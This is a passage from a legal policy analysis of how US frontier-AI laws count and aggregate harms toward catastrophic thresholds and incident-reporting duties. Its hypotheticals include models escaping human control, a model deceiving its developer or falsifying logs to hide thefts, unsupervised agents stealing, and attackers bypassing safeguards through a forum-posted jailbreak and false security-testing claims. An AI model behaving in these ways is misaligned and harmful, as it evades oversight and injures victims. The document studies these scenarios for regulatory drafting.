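A clause that joins harms with the same cause, without limiting what counts as a cause, can easily end up joining all qualifying harms that involve the same model. The three state laws require material contribution, so the developer's activity is among the causes of every qualifying harm. If releasing the model can count as the "same origin", all qualifying harms involving that model share an origin and can be counted together.

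The best argument against treating the release as the "same origin" is that every case would then pass the linking test, and courts usually try to give each phrase in a law some effect. A developer could fairly argue that the phrase must mean something closer to the harm. But that argument doesn't establish how much closer, and a drafter shouldn't rely on a presumption that every phrase has an effect to set the main limit on the total.

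Replacing "origin" with "defect" helps only if the law also controls how broadly someone can describe the defect. In the example, the safeguards didn't block the forum bypass, and they didn't detect false claims about security testing. If these are two separate defects, the largest group is the eight bypass attacks. But a regulator could describe both failures as one defect, "the model helps people attack companies", and all twelve attacks would count together.

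A strict clause, by contrast, can leave out related attacks. Suppose the law joins attacks only if they come from one act or one plan. The three copiers never spoke to Gang A or to each other, so their intrusions aren't counted, and the total is $750 million at most. This is a serious gap in a law meant to warn officials about dangerous weaknesses in a model, because a weakness becomes a widespread danger when strangers copy the method of attack. One correction to the safeguards could have stopped all eight attacks.

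A clause about bypasses can still be too strict if it requires the same prompt. The copiers might each have reworded or translated the forum post. If every rewording counted as a new bypass, only Gang A's five attacks would be counted together. The clause should treat versions as the same bypass if they exploit the same weakness, since the developer would have to correct that weakness.

UK-style wording about a "particular happening" can leave out a related attack. The forum post is a happening, and the attacks that followed it are attributable to it. If one of the three people found the same weakness independently, that attack isn't attributable to the post, even though the same correction would have stopped it. The other seven attacks total $1.05 billion, which only just passes the threshold. The release of the model is also a happening, so this wording allows all harms from one model to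 be counted together unless the law expressly excludes the release.

### Four wordings compared

| Wording | Total for the twelve intrusions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "same origin" | Anything from $450 million to $1.8 billion | Doesn't fix the level of cause |
| "same root cause" | Probably $1.2 billion, possibly $1.8 billion | Depends on where the investigation stops |
| "same defect or vulnerability" | $1.2 billion if read as one specific weakness | Misses harm from a model that worked as intended |
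| "same actor or plan" | $750 million | Misses copied attacks and unidentified attackers |

"Same origin" is usefully flexible. No legislature can list every way that AI harm might spread, and a court could apply the phrase to a kind of failure that nobody had predicted. It suits a scheme in which a regulator will publish guidance and mistakes have small consequences. Otherwise it invites years of argument, as has happened in the many lawsuits over how many "occurrences" an insurance policy covers.

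"Same root cause" has a similar problem. A root cause is the underlying cause that an investigator thinks someone should correct to prevent a repeat. One investigator may stop at the bypass, while another may ask why the safeguards missed it and conclude that the developer tested them badly before release. The second conclusion could join all twelve intrusions, because bad testing also explains why the model believed the false claims. If the developer investigates, it decides which cause to stop at.

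"Same defect or vulnerability" suits most duties to assess and manage risk, because the developer is likely to have evidence about the defect in its own records and may be able to fix or mitigate it. But "vulnerability" could also mean a flaw in the victims' software. If attackers use twelve different models to exploit one flaw in a popular email program, the shared flaw reveals little about how dangerous any of the models is. A drafter who wants to measure the danger from a model should therefore limit the phrase to defects or vulnerabilities in the model and its safeguards.

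The phrase leaves out harm that occurs without a defect. For example, a developer might sell an agent for aggressive debt collection that works as designed and extorts hundreds of people. The Paris Convention's formula would cover this because any occurrence can qualify, but there may be no "defect" to join the extortions. Adding a reference to the same instruction or configuration would help.

A "same actor or plan" clause suits criminal campaigns because, unlike a defect clause, it joins a gang's attacks even if the gang changes its method every week. But applying it requires identifying the gang, and a developer often knows which prompts led to an attack without knowing who typed them. A cause clause is easier to apply in such cases. The "same actor or plan" clause is easier to apply when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers, because the developer then has no prompts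 to compare.

### Harm with several causes

Each of the eight bypass attacks probably had other causes. One company had a weak password, another had ignored a security warning, and a third had no backups. If the law requires the shared cause to be the only cause, no two attacks will count together. If the law requires it to be the main cause, the developer can argue that the weak password mattered more than the bypass.

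The state laws already have a better standard, material contribution. A drafter can also use it to link events, by requiring that the same fault materially contributed to each one. The bypass meets this test in all eight cases, but a trivial common factor, such as all the victims using the same web hosting company, does not.

Sometimes a loss has two causes and nobody can tell how much of it each one caused. Under Article 3(b) of the Paris Convention, when a nuclear incident and another incident jointly cause damage, the part due to the other incident counts as nuclear damage to the extent that it is "not reasonably separable" from the part due to the nuclear incident.

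Suppose six intrusions through one bypass have cost $900 million. A seventh hits a port on the day of a storm, and the port loses $300 million. Engineers can attribute $50 million to the intrusion and $100 million to the storm, but can't divide the other $150 million. Under a rule like Article 3(b), the undivided $150 million counts along with the $50 million, which brings the total to $1.1 billion. If only damage clearly due to the intrusion counts, the total is $950 million.

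The Paris rule is generous because it is meant to compensate people. It suits a duty to assess risk, where including too much is a fairly minor mistake. A legislature could reasonably ask for an estimate of the AI system's share of the damage when the threshold triggers a power to suspend a model. The Paris rule would be a poor choice for an immunity, since uncertainty about the cause would widen the immunity.

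An event can also belong to more than one group, sharing a different cause with each. Intrusion 4 involves the same bypass as intrusion 6 and the same attacker as intrusion 5. The law should count it once in each group and compare each group with the threshold separately. Otherwise, the word "related" could chain intrusions 5 and 6 together through intrusion 4.

### Causes that investigators find later

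A shared cause often becomes visible only after someone compares the evidence. Suppose the eight bypass attacks happen between January and April, and each victim investigates alone. In September, the developer searches its records and finds that all eight used the same method. Nobody knew until then that the total had passed $1 billion with the seventh attack.

The September discovery should count in deciding whether the attacks share a cause, because that depends on what happened. But the developer's duties should start only once it could have known about the link. A company shouldn't be in breach in April for failing to recognize a pattern that no reasonable search would have found.

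The Paris Convention's deadlines for nuclear damage claims offer a model. Countries may give victims as little as three years to sue, but that period can't begin until the victims know, or reasonably should know, about the damage and the operator responsible. Claims also normally expire 30 years after the incident for death and injury, and ten years after it for other damage. An AI law could likewise start a duty when the developer knows or reasonably should know that the harms are linked, and set a fixed period after which old events can't be reopened.

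The phrase "reasonably should know" is important because a test of actual knowledge would reward a developer for not looking. This standard is still not very demanding on its own, so a legislature could also require the developer to compare serious attacks when it learns of them and to keep the relevant records for a year or two.

If a series counts as one incident, the law may also need to give it a date. *Part VI Prevention of Pollution* of the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 treats repeated oil leaks with the same origin as one discharge, and measures taken after the first leak count as taken after the whole discharge. Without that rule, an owner could argue that booms put out between the first and second leaks came too early to qualify as a response. An AI law could similarly use the date of the first event to decide which costs count, but start the developer's duties only when the link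 between the events is reasonably apparent.

An official may have to decide whether to restrict a model before a full investigation is finished. The law could let the official join attacks provisionally if they more likely than not share a cause, and require a new decision when better evidence arrives. EU reporting rules for financial firms make a similar allowance by referring to an "apparent" root cause. A provisional link is less suitable as a basis for immunity, since a victim may lose a claim because of a connection that later turns out to be wrong.

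### Wording that fixes the level of cause

A drafter who wants the bypass level, and not the model level, could write:

> In the definition of catastrophic risk, "incident" includes two or more events if the same specific fault materially contributed to each. A specific fault is one defect in a frontier model's behaviour, one weakness in its safeguards or one error in its configuration, if a targeted correction would probably have prevented the events. Events may share a fault even if different people caused them or used different versions of the same method. A model's existence, general capabilities, training as a whole and release are not specific faults.

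On the facts above, this definition joins the eight bypass attacks, which together caused $1.2 billion in harm. The other four might share a different weakness, since the same kind of lie worked on the model each time, but they total only $600 million. The word "targeted" is meant to stop a regulator from joining all twelve by arguing that the developer could have retrained the model to refuse any work on computer security.

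Excluding general capabilities and training as shared causes could separate harms that come from the same dangerous tendency. Suppose a model has a broad tendency to escape human control, and it escapes in different ways at ten companies. No targeted correction would have prevented all ten escapes, so they might count separately, although the tendency is more alarming than any single bug. A legislature worried about loss of control could name this tendency as a specific fault, but for such a model the clause would then come close to counting harms by model.

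The definition also doesn't join attacks by one gang that uses a different weakness each time. Joining those would require a link based on the attacker. The definition has no time limit either, so attacks through an old bypass in a downloaded model could keep adding to the total for years. Limiting the total to events within twelve months of each other would include all eight attacks in the example and exclude a copycat who tries the same method three years later.

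## Adding up harm by model or by period

New York's original RAISE Act set a threshold without mentioning incidents at all. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025. Its term "critical harm" covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or that did $1 billion or more in damage to rights in money or property. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) has no "single incident", no "series" and no time limit. It was enough if a large developer caused or materially enabled the harm by using, storing or releasing a frontier model, in one of two ways:

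- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention, if a human doing the same thing would commit a crime under New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

This definition was in force for eight days at most. The Act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after signing, and the governor signed its replacement on March 27. Like the definition in Illinois's SB 3444, it is still a useful example of one with no counting rule.

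### Why the wording allows a running total

Suppose a developer releases one frontier model and, over four years, unsupervised agents running on it steal $1 million from each of 1,000 businesses. No two thefts have the same owner, plan or method. Each theft is a crime, and the release of the model materially enabled all of them. The losses come to exactly $1 billion, which was enough under the original Act. The definition does not separate one theft from another, so a literal reading results in model-level counting, where all the thefts enabled by the model add up to one critical harm.

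A court might have resisted this reading, though the argument against it is weak. The Act required developers to report each "safety incident", which included "a known incidence of critical harm", and to give its date. A date suggests a single event, but a running total also reaches the threshold on a particular date, in this case the day of the thousandth theft.

A better argument is that courts sometimes supply a counting rule when a statute has none. The Department of Justice's *Aggregation*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors, describes a federal theft law with a $5,000 minimum and no rule on whether smaller thefts can be added together to reach it. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the government add up thefts that belonged to a single scheme. It later required the thefts to fall within the same one-year period. A New York court could have read similar limits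 into "critical harm". The 1,000 thefts would then not have counted together, because they were neither part of a single scheme nor within the same period, but developers could not have known this in advance.

The Act's deployment ban also favoured a narrower reading. A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". If critical harm included every qualifying loss over a model's lifetime, almost any popular model would carry some risk of it, and the whole ban would depend on the word "unreasonable".

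### Limits in the original text

Even read literally, the Act did not count everything that went wrong with a model towards the threshold. Harm from bad medical advice or faulty code counted only if it came through one of the two listed routes. But the criminal route covered far more crimes than the murder, assault, extortion and theft in the current law, and the Act did not exclude losses in the value of equity.

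Causation also limited which harms counted. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. This test is hard to meet when a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help. It may not have applied when an AI agent stole on its own, because there might be no intervening person. If so, the strictest causation test did little to limit the counting of such thefts, which are the kind of harm that adds up most easily.

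The words "a frontier model" suggest a separate total for each model. If a developer's two models each enabled $600 million in thefts, neither total would reach $1 billion. However, a court could read the phrase as plural and add the thefts together, for a total of $1.2 billion. It is also unclear whether harm from the two routes could be combined, for example 60 people injured by a nerve agent and 50 by an unsupervised model.

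### What the move to "single incident" changed

The new counting rule probably came with a larger set of changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that used much of California's wording and kept some of the original provisions.

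The amendment lowered the threshold for a single disaster but made it much harder to reach through repeated harm. The table is based on a literal reading of the original Act and a narrow reading of "incident", with the assumption that one unsupervised model is responsible in each case.

| Case | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoning seriously injures 60 people | Does not pass | Passes |
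| Ten poisonings over two years seriously injure 12 people each | Passes at 120 people | Does not pass; 12 each |
| 1,000 thefts of $1 million over four years | Passes at $1 billion | Does not pass; $1 million each |
| One theft of exactly $1 billion | Passes | Does not pass; the loss must exceed $1 billion |
| One arson attack destroys a $2 billion factory | Passes | Passes only if it is also a cyberattack or the model has evaded control |

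The last row comes from the shorter list of crimes, so it would stay the same if New York restored the old counting rule.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that the amendment also removed the ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties. The cap is now $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for later ones, down from $30 million. New York therefore adopted a stricter count while reducing the consequences. A looser count would have been easier to defend after the ban was gone, because counting too much harm would mainly have led to extra analysis and reporting.

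Cooley also describes an annual audit and whistleblower protections in the original Act. Neither is in the version that AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists as enacted, so the firm was probably working from an earlier draft. The best text for comparing the two laws is print 6453-B or its Senate equivalent, 6953-B.

### What counts as one model

Model-level counting needs a rule for deciding when two models are the same. Developers update their models every few months, customers train their own copies, and other companies build products on top. Suppose that in one year a developer's technology is involved in these qualifying losses:

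| Model | Qualifying losses |
|---|---|
| Version 1 | $400 million |
| Version 2, made by training version 1 further | $350 million |
| A customer's fine-tuned copy of version 1 | $200 million |
| A smaller model trained on version 2's outputs and sold under another name | $150 million |
| Version 3, trained from scratch | $300 million |

The threshold is more than $1 billion, and each way of defining a model gives a different total:

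| What "one model" means | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | $400 million | Does not pass |
| The same original training run, including the customer's copy | $950 million | Does not pass |
| The same training run, plus models trained on its outputs | $1.1 billion | Passes |
| The same brand name | $1.05 billion | Passes |
| Anything derived from the developer's models | $1.4 billion | Passes |

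New York's laws contain several clues about what counts as a separate model, but lawmakers wrote them for other purposes. The original Act treated a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs (knowledge distillation) as a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. That suggests the smaller model is a separate model with its own total of harm. But the criminal route referred to conduct by "an artificial intelligence model", which did not have to be the frontier model itself. If version 2 materially enabled the smaller model's thefts, the $150 million could arguably count towards version 2 as well.

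The amended law drops the distillation rule. It requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which implies that a heavily modified model is still a version of the old one. But the computing threshold in the New York State Senate's amended text includes work a developer does on "a preceding foundation model", which implies that the result is a new model. These phrases work well enough for deciding when to publish a report or how much computing to count, but they would not settle a dispute over the table.

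Environmental law has a similar problem with the word "facility". Companies add up releases of a hazardous substance from one facility, but not always from separate facilities on the same land. In *Questions and Answers on Release Notification Requirements and Reportable Quantity Adjustments* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concludes that when chemicals are used to de-ice aircraft, the facility could arguably be the truck, the aircraft or the entire airport, depending on the circumstances. Physical boundaries don't always settle what counts as one facility, and AI models have no physical boundaries.

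Identical weights would be the worst choice for a law. A developer could restart the total with a minor update, even if the dangerous behaviour stayed the same. Brand names have the opposite problem as well, because a company can give one name to unrelated models or sell the same model under two names. The original training run is harder to manipulate and usually appears in the developer's own records. A drafter could write:

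> "The same model" includes every version that results from further training of the same original model, whoever carries out that training.

This would give a total of $950 million in the example. It helps victims of fine-tuned copies but burdens developers who publish their weights, since strangers may train thousands of copies. The law could exclude a copy's harm if the original model did not materially contribute to it, for instance because the customer's own training added the dangerous ability.

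Harm is also harder to add up by model when a product uses more than one. If an agent uses one company's model to find a weakness and another's to write the attack, both may contribute materially to a $200 million loss. Each model's total can include the full $200 million, as long as nobody adds the two totals together. If a product switches between models automatically and keeps no record of which one it used, a regulator may not be able to assign the loss to any one model.

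### Totals grow with use

If a law adds up harm by model, the total depends on how many people use the model as well as on how dangerous it is. If a model has 500 million users and qualifying losses average $2.50 per user each year, the yearly total is $1.25 billion. Losses could reach that level if unsupervised agents stole $500 from one in every 200 users each year.

If N is the number of users and L is the average qualifying loss per user each year, the total reaches a threshold T after

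t = T / (N × L) years.

| Users | Loss per user each year | Yearly total | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | $2.50 | $1.25 billion | Less than 10 months |
| 100 million | $2.50 | $250 million | 4 years |
| 1 million | $500 | $500 million | 2 years |
| 1 million | $2.50 | $2.5 million | 400 years |

The model with losses of $500 per user is 200 times as harmful to each user as the most popular one, but it takes more than twice as long to reach the threshold. A widely used model can also reach a casualty threshold with a low rate of harm. If a model has 500 million users, one qualifying death or serious injury per 5 million users each year adds up to 100 a year, which is enough to meet the threshold in the original RAISE Act.

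One argument for counting this way is that a loss of $1.25 billion is a heavy burden on the public even if each victim loses only $500. A developer with 500 million users can also usually afford to prevent more of it. A law about the total cost of AI crime should include these thefts. But the right responses to them are refunds, fraud controls and better customer support, whereas a catastrophic-risk plan is meant to prepare a company for weapons, major attacks and loss of control.

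It is also unclear who would keep the total. The original RAISE Act required developers to keep test results for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, but it did not require them to record losses. A victim of a $500 theft may never report it to the developer.

Counting only one year of harm would stop the total from growing as a model ages, but the total would still be higher for models with more users. In the table, only the model with 500 million users would pass $1 billion in a year.

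### Three laws that count by period

Several US laws use a fixed length of time to limit what counts together. Three of them cover computer crime, chemical releases and cash.

#### One year of computer losses

The federal computer-fraud statute, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, sets heavier penalties for some offenses if they cause at least $5,000 in "loss to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period." For a first offense of recklessly damaging a computer after breaking into it, the maximum prison sentence rises from one year to five.

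The losses can belong to different victims. When the federal government brings the case, it can also count losses from "a related course of conduct" that affects other computers. Suppose an intruder causes $2,000 in losses at each of three companies over five months as part of one scheme. Prosecutors can count all $6,000. A company that sues the intruder cannot use the related-conduct rule, so it may be able to count only its own $2,000 and need another ground for its claim, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety.

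The statute also imposes the heavier penalties for damage to ten or more computers within any one-year period, regardless of the financial loss. An attacker who damages 12 computers at a cost of $100 each would meet this test, even though the $1,200 total is far below the monetary threshold. An AI law could similarly set a threshold for the number of victims, which would cover a widespread attack even when nobody could estimate the losses.

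#### Twenty-four hours of chemical releases

Under federal law, the person in charge of a facility or vessel must immediately notify the National Response Center when a release of a hazardous substance equals or exceeds its reportable quantity "in any 24-hour period" (*Notification requirements*, 40 CFR 302.6, 1998). EPA still describes the rule this way. The reportable quantity for most substances is between 1 and 5,000 pounds.

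Under EPA guidance, a facility must add up its releases of the same substance, even if one is a gas and the other a liquid. If the reportable quantity is ten pounds and the facility releases nine pounds and then two more later that day, it must report. Different substances aren't added together, so releasing half the reportable quantity of one chemical and half that of another requires no report.

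Radioactive materials are an exception. For a mixture with known contents, the company divides the amount of each material by that material's reportable quantity and adds the fractions. It must report if the sum is at least 1. AI laws could use the same method for disasters that combine casualties and property damage. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million of property meets neither of the current state thresholds, but

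45/50 + 950/1,000 = 1.85,

which is well above 1. Such a rule would widen the definition considerably, so a legislature would need to decide whether half of each threshold really amounts to a catastrophe.

According to EPA's *Multiple Releases During 24-Hour Period*, if the first release is large enough to report, the facility reports that amount and does not need to give a second notice for another release in the same 24 hours. If a later release takes the 24-hour total over the limit, the facility reports the combined quantity.

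A related law on notifying state and local officials set no time period of its own. EPA's *EPCRA Release Notification of RQ in Any 24-Hour Period* explains that the same 24-hour period applies, because that law covers releases that would require notice under the federal rule. An agency can therefore sometimes fill a gap in a counting rule, but EPA could take the period from a closely connected law, and the original RAISE Act had no such law to draw on.

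#### One business day of cash

Banks must report large cash transactions to the government. Section 1010.313 of title 31, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The current text, Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, counts transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches together, so a customer can't avoid the total by visiting several of them.

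Because the business day is a fixed period, whether two deposits are added together depends on which day each one falls in. If a customer deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, neither day's total passes $10,000. If the deposits are on Saturday and Monday, the bank must report the $12,000 total, because the rule treats weekend deposits as arriving on the next business day.

Customers could exploit these boundaries, so a companion rule bans splitting transactions to evade a report. The definitions for carrying money across the border, which BankersOnline's *General Provisions* reprints, include a safeguard in the counting rule itself. They cover more than $10,000 moved on one calendar day, or on one or more days if the purpose is to evade reporting.

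#### Time is never the only condition

| Law | What must connect the amounts | Period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | The same offense or, in federal government cases, a related course of conduct | Any one year | At least $5,000 |
| Hazardous releases | The same substance and facility | Any 24 hours | At least the reportable quantity |
| Cash reports | The same person and bank | One business day | More than $10,000 |

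All three laws combine the period with some other connection. A bank, for example, doesn't add up all its customers' deposits for the day. An AI law that added up all the harm involving one model in a year would be closer to adding up all those deposits than to any of the three laws, because the model may be the only connection between millions of people.

### Calendar and rolling periods

A calendar period starts and ends on fixed dates, while a rolling period can start at any time. "Any 1-year period" is rolling, so it can run from March to March as well as from January to December. New York's revenue test for large developers uses a calendar period, the "preceding calendar year".

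Suppose one campaign causes $600 million in damage in December and $600 million more in January. Under a calendar-year rule, neither year's damage exceeds a $1 billion threshold. Under a rolling-year rule, the two months count together, and the $1.2 billion total exceeds it. In the most extreme case, a calendar-year rule could miss $2 billion of damage in two days, with exactly $1 billion on December 31 and the same on January 1.

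Every calendar year is also one of the possible rolling years, so the highest rolling total is at least as large as the highest calendar total. Changing from calendar to rolling years can therefore add cases that reach the threshold but never remove any. The change requires little extra calculation, because the developer only has to add up the losses from the 12 months ending on the day of each new loss.

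Calendar periods suit annual reports and revenue tests, where everyone benefits from a fixed closing date. For harm, a rolling period is better because an attacker's timing shouldn't decide whether the harm meets the threshold. A rolling period can still miss harm that is spread over a longer time. A campaign that causes $80 million in damage a month reaches only $960 million in any 12 months, although it causes $1.92 billion over two years.

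Rolling periods make forecasts more complicated. If a model has a 10% chance of passing the threshold in each calendar year and the years are independent, the chance that it does so in at least one of five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that it does so in some rolling 12-month period within those five years is at least as high. A law based on future risk should therefore specify the period to assess, such as the 12 months after release. Otherwise, two developers could report very different risks for the same model.

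The law also needs to say what happens after the total passes the threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business that has reported large cash payments must file another report when "previously unreportable payments" for the same or related transactions exceed $10,000 within 12 months. Payments already reported don't count again. An AI reporting rule could reset the total in the same way, so that a developer with $1.1 billion in reported losses would not have to file again after every $500 theft. A reset would make less sense for a power to suspend a model, because reporting the danger doesn't remove it.

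### The date of the act or the date of the harm

A clause that adds up harm over a period must specify whether the date of the act or the date of the harm counts. Suppose an AI agent hides malware in twelve companies' systems in March 2027. The malware destroys $100 million of data at each of six companies that April and at each of the other six in June 2028. If the date of the act counts, all $1.2 billion falls in March 2027. If the date of the harm counts, no 12-month period includes more than $600 million.

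If the agent instead plants the malware over two years and sets it all to activate on one day, counting by the date of the harm gives $1.2 billion, while counting by the date of the act may split that total between periods.

The computer-fraud statute applies its one-year period to the loss. Loss includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, so the total can keep growing after the intruder has left. A similar federal statute on stolen card numbers and other access devices covers someone who uses such devices during a one-year period and obtains at least $1,000 "during that period", so both the conduct and the gain must fall within the year. The chemical rule uses the date of the release, regardless of any later effects on people's health.

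For an AI law about dangerous models, the date of the act is usually better than the date of the harm. It groups harms by when the model behaved dangerously, and it lets the law count a pathogen's victims together even if some fall ill months later. Investigators may not know when an agent entered a system, though, even if they know when data disappeared. The law could use the date of the harm when the date of the act is unknown.

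The date when harm is discovered should affect deadlines but not the count, as with a shared cause that investigators find late. Victims of computer fraud, for example, have two years to sue from the date of the act or from the date they discover the damage. If an AI law counted harms by the date of discovery, ten years of small thefts uncovered by one audit could all count towards a single year.

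### Keeping ordinary harm out

A rule based on conduct excludes whole categories of harm. In the example with 500 million users, the $2.50 would not count under the original RAISE Act if it came from agents booking the wrong flights, because that is not a crime with the required mental state. But the rule still counts ordinary crime, and agents can commit a lot of it. A shorter list of crimes helps only if it leaves out those that are both small and common, and the current state laws include theft, which is probably the most common.

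A causation requirement excludes losses that would have happened in much the same way without the model. It works best when each case can be examined, but nobody can investigate a million thefts of $500. A developer and a regulator would both have to estimate from a sample how much of the loss the model caused, and their estimates might differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

A law can also compare harm with its usual level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous releases*, a facility with a steady, predictable release of a hazardous substance doesn't have to report it every day. The facility notifies the authorities at the start and gives the release's normal range, based on 24-hour releases over the preceding year. After that, it must report any increase above the top of the range, and a change in the source or composition counts as a new release.

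An AI law could similarly compare a model's losses with their normal range. If a model's qualifying losses have been between $80 million and $110 million a month, the total may pass $1 billion every year without anything having changed. A month with $160 million in losses would be more informative. The comparison should use losses per user, because growth in users would otherwise push the total above the range even if the model were no more dangerous. A law using this method would also accept whatever level of harm was normal at the start. The chemical rule lets a facility raise its normal range after reporting an increase, which would be too lenient if the harm were deaths.

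The simplest limit on property damage is a minimum size for each attack. If only attacks that cost at least $1 million counted, the $500 thefts would be excluded and thirty extortions of $40 million each would still count. The minimum must apply to the whole attack rather than to each victim, because otherwise malware that cost a million people $2,000 each would be excluded despite causing $2 billion in damage. EPA does not allow a comparable exclusion for chemicals, because it believes officials need reports of even very diluted releases to decide whether to respond. There is no sensible minimum for casualties, so a law has to rely on the limits on conduct and causation instead.

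These limits can go into one clause:

> Property damage from separate attacks counts together if the same model carried them out without human supervision within any 12-month period, and each attack caused at least $1 million in damage across all its victims.

The clause seems to give the right result in two contrasting cases. It adds together twelve bank thefts of $100 million each in one week, for a total of $1.2 billion. If the agents of twelve unconnected customers commit the same thefts at even intervals over three years, any 12-month period includes at most five of them, so the total is at most $500 million.

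In other cases, the clause still fails to separate a campaign from ordinary crime. Suppose one agent steals $5 million from each of 300 companies in a year, for a total of $1.5 billion. Suppose also that 200 unconnected agents running on another model each cause a loss of $5.8 million, for a total of $1.16 billion. Both sets of losses pass the clause's test. Raising the minimum loss to $5.5 million would exclude the single agent's campaign and keep the 200 unconnected losses, which is the opposite of what the clause should do. Only a test that links the losses, such as the same agent or the same instructions, can count the campaign without counting the unconnected crimes.

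## Counting rules in incident-reporting duties

A test that links losses helps only if someone notices the link. Under the state frontier AI laws, this is mostly the responsibility of the developer, which must report a critical safety incident within a fixed time. The counting rule affects which events the developer must report. A law that joins events into a series must also specify when the reporting period starts, since the link may become apparent only months after the first loss.

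### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list.

| Kind of incident | Harm needed | Does the catastrophe threshold matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | One death or bodily injury | No |
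| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Probably more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, directly |
| The developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, indirectly |

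Replacing the single-incident clause with a looser rule would widen only two of the four kinds of reportable incident, the materialized risk and the deceptive model. For the other two, stolen weights and loss of control, one injury already meets the harm requirement. The laws require "bodily injury" there, not "serious injury", so a broken finger might be enough.

The table says "probably" because the reporting duty can be read in two ways. Suppose a terrorist releases a nerve agent in a stadium with a model's expert help. The attack could easily have killed 200 people, but it kills 12. The better reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when there are more than 50 casualties. On that reading, the developer has no duty to report the attack, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. But one could also argue that the risk materialized when the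 agent was released and that the 12 deaths are harm resulting from it, so the developer would have to report it.

There is a similar gap for property damage. If a model escapes and destroys $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the loss of control doesn't count as a reportable incident, because that category requires a death or injury. Part of this gap dates from September 2025, in the bill's last weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made that month to address opposition concerns, and one of them limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

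Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but whether it must be reported still depends on the counting rule. A model that falsifies its logs to hide help with a bioweapon clearly shows increased catastrophic risk, but one that does so to hide thousands of small thefts may not, because under a single-incident clause those thefts don't add up to a catastrophic risk, however many there are.

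### What starts each clock

| State | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
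| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives two starting points for the reporting clock, a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Because they are joined by "or", a developer could argue that it may use the later one and wait for a formal determination. That reading would give the reasonable-belief wording almost no effect, because belief usually comes first, so a court would more likely start the clock at the earlier point. Illinois avoids the argument by using only reasonable belief, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the Act as signed, confirms.

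All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This duty applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If an escaped model is about to shut down a hospital's ventilators but nobody has been hurt yet, the loss of control doesn't count as one, and the 24-hour duty may not apply unless the model also deceived its developer. A drafter could fix this by making the imminent danger itself trigger the duty.

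The laws have no rule for a series of events. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but doesn't have to. It can therefore discover that an incident belongs to a pattern without reporting the pattern, as long as the other events aren't reportable on their own. The required contents of a report also fit a single event, with one date and a short description.

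#### Counting violations

Counting several events as one incident can reduce the penalty for failing to report them. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer fails to report five losses of control that each injured someone, and each failure to report is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $13 million ($1 million plus four times $3 million). If a series clause counts the five as one incident, the maximum could fall to $1 million.

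Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's penalty cap at $1 million per violation, so the same change could cut the maximum there from $5 million to $1 million. A series clause for reporting should therefore state that joining events into a series doesn't merge any separate duties to report them.

### European tests for recurring incidents

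Two EU regulations deal directly with small incidents that add up, one for financial firms and the other for certain digital companies, such as cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. The tests below are as the European Commission adopted them in 2024, so a drafter who borrows one should check the current consolidated text.

#### Finance

Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 fills in details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technology failures at financial firms. Firms must report major incidents. Under Article 8(2), incidents that are too small to be major count as one major incident if they meet all of these conditions:

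- they have occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

To meet the criteria, an incident normally has to affect critical services and pass at least two thresholds, such as €100,000 in costs and losses or two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function. Malicious access that may lead to data loss can be enough without a second threshold.

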